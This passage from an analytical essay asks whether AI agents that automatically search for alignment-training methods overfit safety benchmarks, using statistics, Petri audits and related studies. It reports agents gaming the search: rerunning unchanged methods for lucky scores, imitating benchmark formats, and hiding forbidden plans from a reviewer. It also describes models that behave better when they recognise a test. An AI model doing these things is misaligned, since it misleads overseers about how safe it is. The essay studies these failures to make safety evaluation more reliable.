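4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. It returns an overall score and a score for each benchmark, but never shows the agents the scored items.
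5. The evaluator disqualifies the method if the model has become significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{untrained score}}{1 - \text{untrained score}}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 35% but the geometric mean is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.04)^{1/3} \approx 22\%$.

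The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. Chen and colleagues then checked these gains in three other settings. The first was a benchmark that the agents had no information about, which tested the same failure in new scenarios, on a new subject or in a new format. The second was a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The third was Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents a situation and talks to the model under test for several turns, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge then rates the conversation.

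The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and under Petri in almost every comparison at both model sizes. For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri is the cleaner test there.

These results show that the gains are at least partly real. They don't measure the adaptivity gap, because the held-out benchmarks were designed to differ from the original ones, and that difference could explain a smaller gain. Beating an untrained model is also a weak test, since a method could lose most of its gain and still do so.

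A further check covered methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The table gives their Petri ratings from 100 audits each, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came in the lower half. On deception, the winner scored much higher on the benchmark than a method from the middle but was no safer. Adaptive overfitting could produce such a plateau. Two other possible explanations, both mentioned in the paper, are that the benchmarks' upper range measures something the audit doesn't, and that small models can't become much safer in half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues also point out that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show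 that the gains level off.

### The best of 1,000 candidates on 200 prompts

A simple calculation gives an idea of how misleading a lucky alignment score can be. Suppose an automated search produces 1,000 candidate models that all misbehave on 5% of prompts, and that their failures are independent. The search scores each one on the same 200 prompts. A candidate fails 10 times on average, but the number varies. The chance that a given candidate fails at most twice is

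$$\Pr[X \le 2] = \sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{200}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,200-j} \approx 0.0023$$

and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

$$1-(1-0.0023)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

So the winner will probably show a failure rate of 1% or less. On 200 fresh prompts it would fail about 10 times, give or take three, like every other candidate. The search would appear to have removed four fifths of the bad behaviour when it had removed none. The inflation could be worse if candidates were designed in response to earlier scores, which these were not.

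The effect is smaller when candidates tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose that every candidate fails on the most difficult 4% of all prompts, and that each fails independently on about 1% of the rest. The true failure rate is still 5%. In a set of 200 prompts, each candidate fails on about eight difficult prompts and two others, but with 1,000 candidates, some will fail on none of the others. The winner therefore shows about eight failures, or 4%, so its measured failure rate is one point too low instead of four. If the test set happens to contain only five difficult prompts, every candidate looks safer than it is, but that is sampling error and is not caused by the search.

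Some agents in the alignment experiment resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, 26 of which were reruns of this kind. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard, though the method it repeated was already effective. Fresh prompts and responses would remove the gains from lucky reruns.

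### Do the conditions for mild overfitting hold?

Test-set size is the weakest point. The benchmarks in the alignment experiment average about 200 test items, and Chen and colleagues set the minimum at only 25. Roelofs and colleagues suggested a minimum of 10,000 for Kaggle contests. With 10,000 prompts, the best of the 1,000 candidates above would show a failure rate of about 4.3%, much closer to the true 5%.

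Small test sets are even less informative when failures are rare. A model that misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts has a 37% chance of showing no failures on a 200-prompt test. Even a perfect result on that test is compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. It can't establish that the rate is as low as 0.01%, a difference that would matter to a company serving millions of conversations a day.

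Large real effects can make up for a small test set, as they did on ImageNet. Suppose the agents try 150 methods on three benchmarks with 200 items each, and every method truly raises the score from 50% to 80%, which closes 60% of the gap. The measured share of the gap closed, averaged over the three benchmarks, has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the best of 150 independent methods would appear to close about 69%. Luck on this scale can't explain the 82% that the winning method achieved on deception, but it could be a sizeable part of the 26% on sycophancy. Luck could also produce differences as large as those Chen and colleagues found when they removed parts of their system, such as the shared forum (six points) or the literature survey (nine points). They treat those differences as suggestive because they ran each version only once.

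The candidates seem to have been similar. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. But two models trained by the same kind of method may fail on different prompts. Mania and colleagues measured similarity between image classifiers item by item, and measuring these models the same way would show how much their similarity protects against overfitting.

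The agents also received several scores for each method, one from each benchmark. Allouah and Duchi showed that this can weaken the protection against overfitting. The ranking here used a single combined score, which limits the problem, but the agents could still see where each method was weak.

Using several benchmarks also had a large benefit. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than no training. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the others was within three percentage points of zero.

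These gains probably failed to carry over because the agents had found something that worked on only one kind of attack, not because of adaptive overfitting. A gain that closes 70% of the gap is far too large to be luck on a few hundred prompts, and most of it would probably remain on new prompts written in the style of the same benchmark. Testing on such prompts would therefore not have revealed how narrow the gain was, which became clear only on a different benchmark.

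Access to test items was well controlled, because the evaluator's files belonged to a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. However, the agents knew the benchmarks' names, could search the web and may have learned about the public ones during training. In ten of the 39 cheating cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts reached the top three. These counts include only the cheating that a monitoring model found, mostly from what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

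### A rebuilt test of truthfulness

No published study seems to have built a fresh replicate of a test for deception, sycophancy or harmful compliance. Haimes and colleagues came closest by rebuilding part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. They couldn't rebuild all of it because its creators had discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that model is no longer available. They therefore wrote new questions to match only the unfiltered ones in the category of common misconceptions.

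The new TruthfulQA questions had to pass four tests of similarity to the old ones. People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A language model trained to tell old from new was right in 53.7% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance. The sentences also had to be about equally similar in meaning, and three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets. By the same standards, Haimes and colleagues found evidence that GSM1k differs from GSM8K.

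Some of the 20 newer models scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. These drops are larger than most on GSM1k. But the check on difficulty is imprecise. For two of the three older models, the difference in scores between the sets was uncertain by seven or eight points, so the new questions could be somewhat harder.

Haimes and colleagues attribute the drops to "evaluation gaming", which covers any influence of the public test on a model's development. Their comparison can't show how much of the drops came from leaked questions and how much from selection by score. Leaks probably played a part, since earlier researchers found that GPT-4 and Mistral 7B could reproduce missing answer options from TruthfulQA word for word in 12% and 15% of cases, respectively. The test also has fixed answers and is scored without a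 judge. Ren and colleagues argue that such truthfulness tests mostly measure how much a model knows, so a model can do well on them and still lie.

MASK itself would allow a better comparison. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of its examples and kept 500 private to track overfitting. Their paper reports results for all 1,500 together, but anyone with access to the private examples could later compare results on the public and private sets, as on Kaggle.

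### Errors that fresh prompts repeat

The next table shows four ways a search could reduce a measured failure rate from 5% to 1%. The figures are invented, and each row assumes a single cause.

| Why the rate fell | Fresh prompts, same judge | Fresh prompts, accurate judge | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate was lucky | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| It exploits an error of the judge | 1% | 5% | 5% |
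| It recognises tests and behaves well in them | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| It really behaves better | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A fresh test set scored by the same judge detects only luck. In the next two cases, the new score would match the original perfectly, and someone used to the results on CIFAR-10 or SQuAD might find that reassuring.

Judges disagree enough for this to matter. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) scored responses to the prompts of five harmful-compliance benchmarks with each benchmark's judging procedure. ForbiddenQuestions' own procedure rated 97% of the responses to its prompts unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. New prompts scored by the original procedure would presumably give about 97% again.

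Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 models and found that the share of unsafe responses varied more when they changed the judging procedure (a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when they changed the prompts (9.9 points). The difference held for eight of the 13 models, and they call it only suggestive because their sample is small. The choice of benchmark hardly affected which models ranked safest and least safe, but one model in the middle moved across nine ranks. Variants of one model compared in a search are likely to differ by small amounts, as the middle-ranked models do.

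Automated search makes a judge's errors more important, because it keeps whatever the judge likes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. In their simplest experiment, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As $n$ grows, the proxy's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. The score from the large model rises at first and can then fall, roughly following the curve

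$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the true score is 0.76 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 0.83 for about 43, and drops to 0.66 for 1,000. The decline comes from the proxy's errors and not from an unlucky choice of prompts, so testing on new prompts with the same proxy would show only progress.

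Chen and colleagues had the same problem with refusals. A judge that checks only for harmful content gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so they rejected methods that made models refuse many more harmless requests. In the single-benchmark searches on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without this check, the search would have selected models like these, and their high scores would have held up on new harmful requests.

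In a longer run, 12 agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, and Petri scored it on ten kinds of harm at once. The model with the highest overall score, 48.0, was rejected because it refused too often. The best accepted model scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed the refusal check.

The winner of that run only just passed. Its refusal rating was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, but the lower end of its confidence interval lay exactly on the limit of 1.024, so a second audit might well have rejected it. General abilities showed a similar pattern in the main experiment. All ten winning models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A search therefore also selects for luck on the safety checks meant to constrain it, so those checks need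 fresh data as much as the main score does.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a broader version of this failure, in which automated research looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that isn't safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

### Models that recognise a test

An accurate judge doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations to see whether they could tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing.

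Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test changes how models behave. After they trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, and more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

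An automated search could make this worse by accident. If a training method makes a model more likely to treat test-like prompts as tests, the model's score improves and the search keeps the method. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness. Their judge rated each conversation from 1, for no sign of awareness, to 10, for an unprompted statement that the model is being tested, with reasons. Untrained models were at the bottom of the scale. The judge can detect awareness only when the model expresses it, so the judge would miss a model that behaves better without saying why.

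Ren and colleagues tried to make MASK's prompts look less like tests. They had people write the prompts because language models tend to use placeholder names, such as "ABC Company", that reveal that a prompt is a test. They also left out obvious role play and silly examples. A replicate that copied the style of a less careful benchmark would also copy its giveaways. Haimes and colleagues note more generally that a set built to match an old one inherits its biases.

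### Why gains may still carry over

New alignment tests are much easier to produce than suitable new photographs. An auditing tool such as Petri needs only a short description of the behaviour to look for, and a language model can then generate as many situations as the budget allows. The week-long runs tested each submitted model in 548 conversations.

The protection that needs the least compute is to generate new scenarios after the search has ended and score only the winner on them. In the example with 1,000 candidates, scoring the winner on 2,000 new prompts would give its 5% failure rate a standard error of about half a percentage point. That takes 2,000 responses, compared with 200,000 for the search. If the audit that guided the search also supplies the final score, that score still includes the winner's luck, as it did with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. The same problem applies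 to an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the gap under Petri, compared with 72% for the released model, but the search also optimized for Petri scores.

However, generated scenarios have a style of their own. In the main audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged the results. Thousands of new conversations would reduce the sampling error but would not reveal any problems that this model consistently misses. Using a different auditor and judge after the search would be a stronger test than adding conversations.

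The methods may also be simple enough to generalise, like those that Bertran and colleagues passed on in 32-token prompts. The core of the winning method for deception in the alignment experiment is simple. It trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally, and to correct false statements but accept true ones. This could plausibly work on prompts nobody has written yet.

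But short descriptions offer little formal protection at this scale. With a 32-token prompt and 200 test items, the error bound from Bertran and colleagues is about 98 points, which rules out almost nothing. The methods in the alignment experiment also grew more complicated as the search went on, and their full descriptions are hundreds of words long.

The evidence that these gains carry over is therefore mainly empirical. It is strongest for large improvements that appear on several different benchmarks and in an audit that played no part in the search. The single-benchmark experiments also had large improvements, but they lacked the variety of benchmarks.
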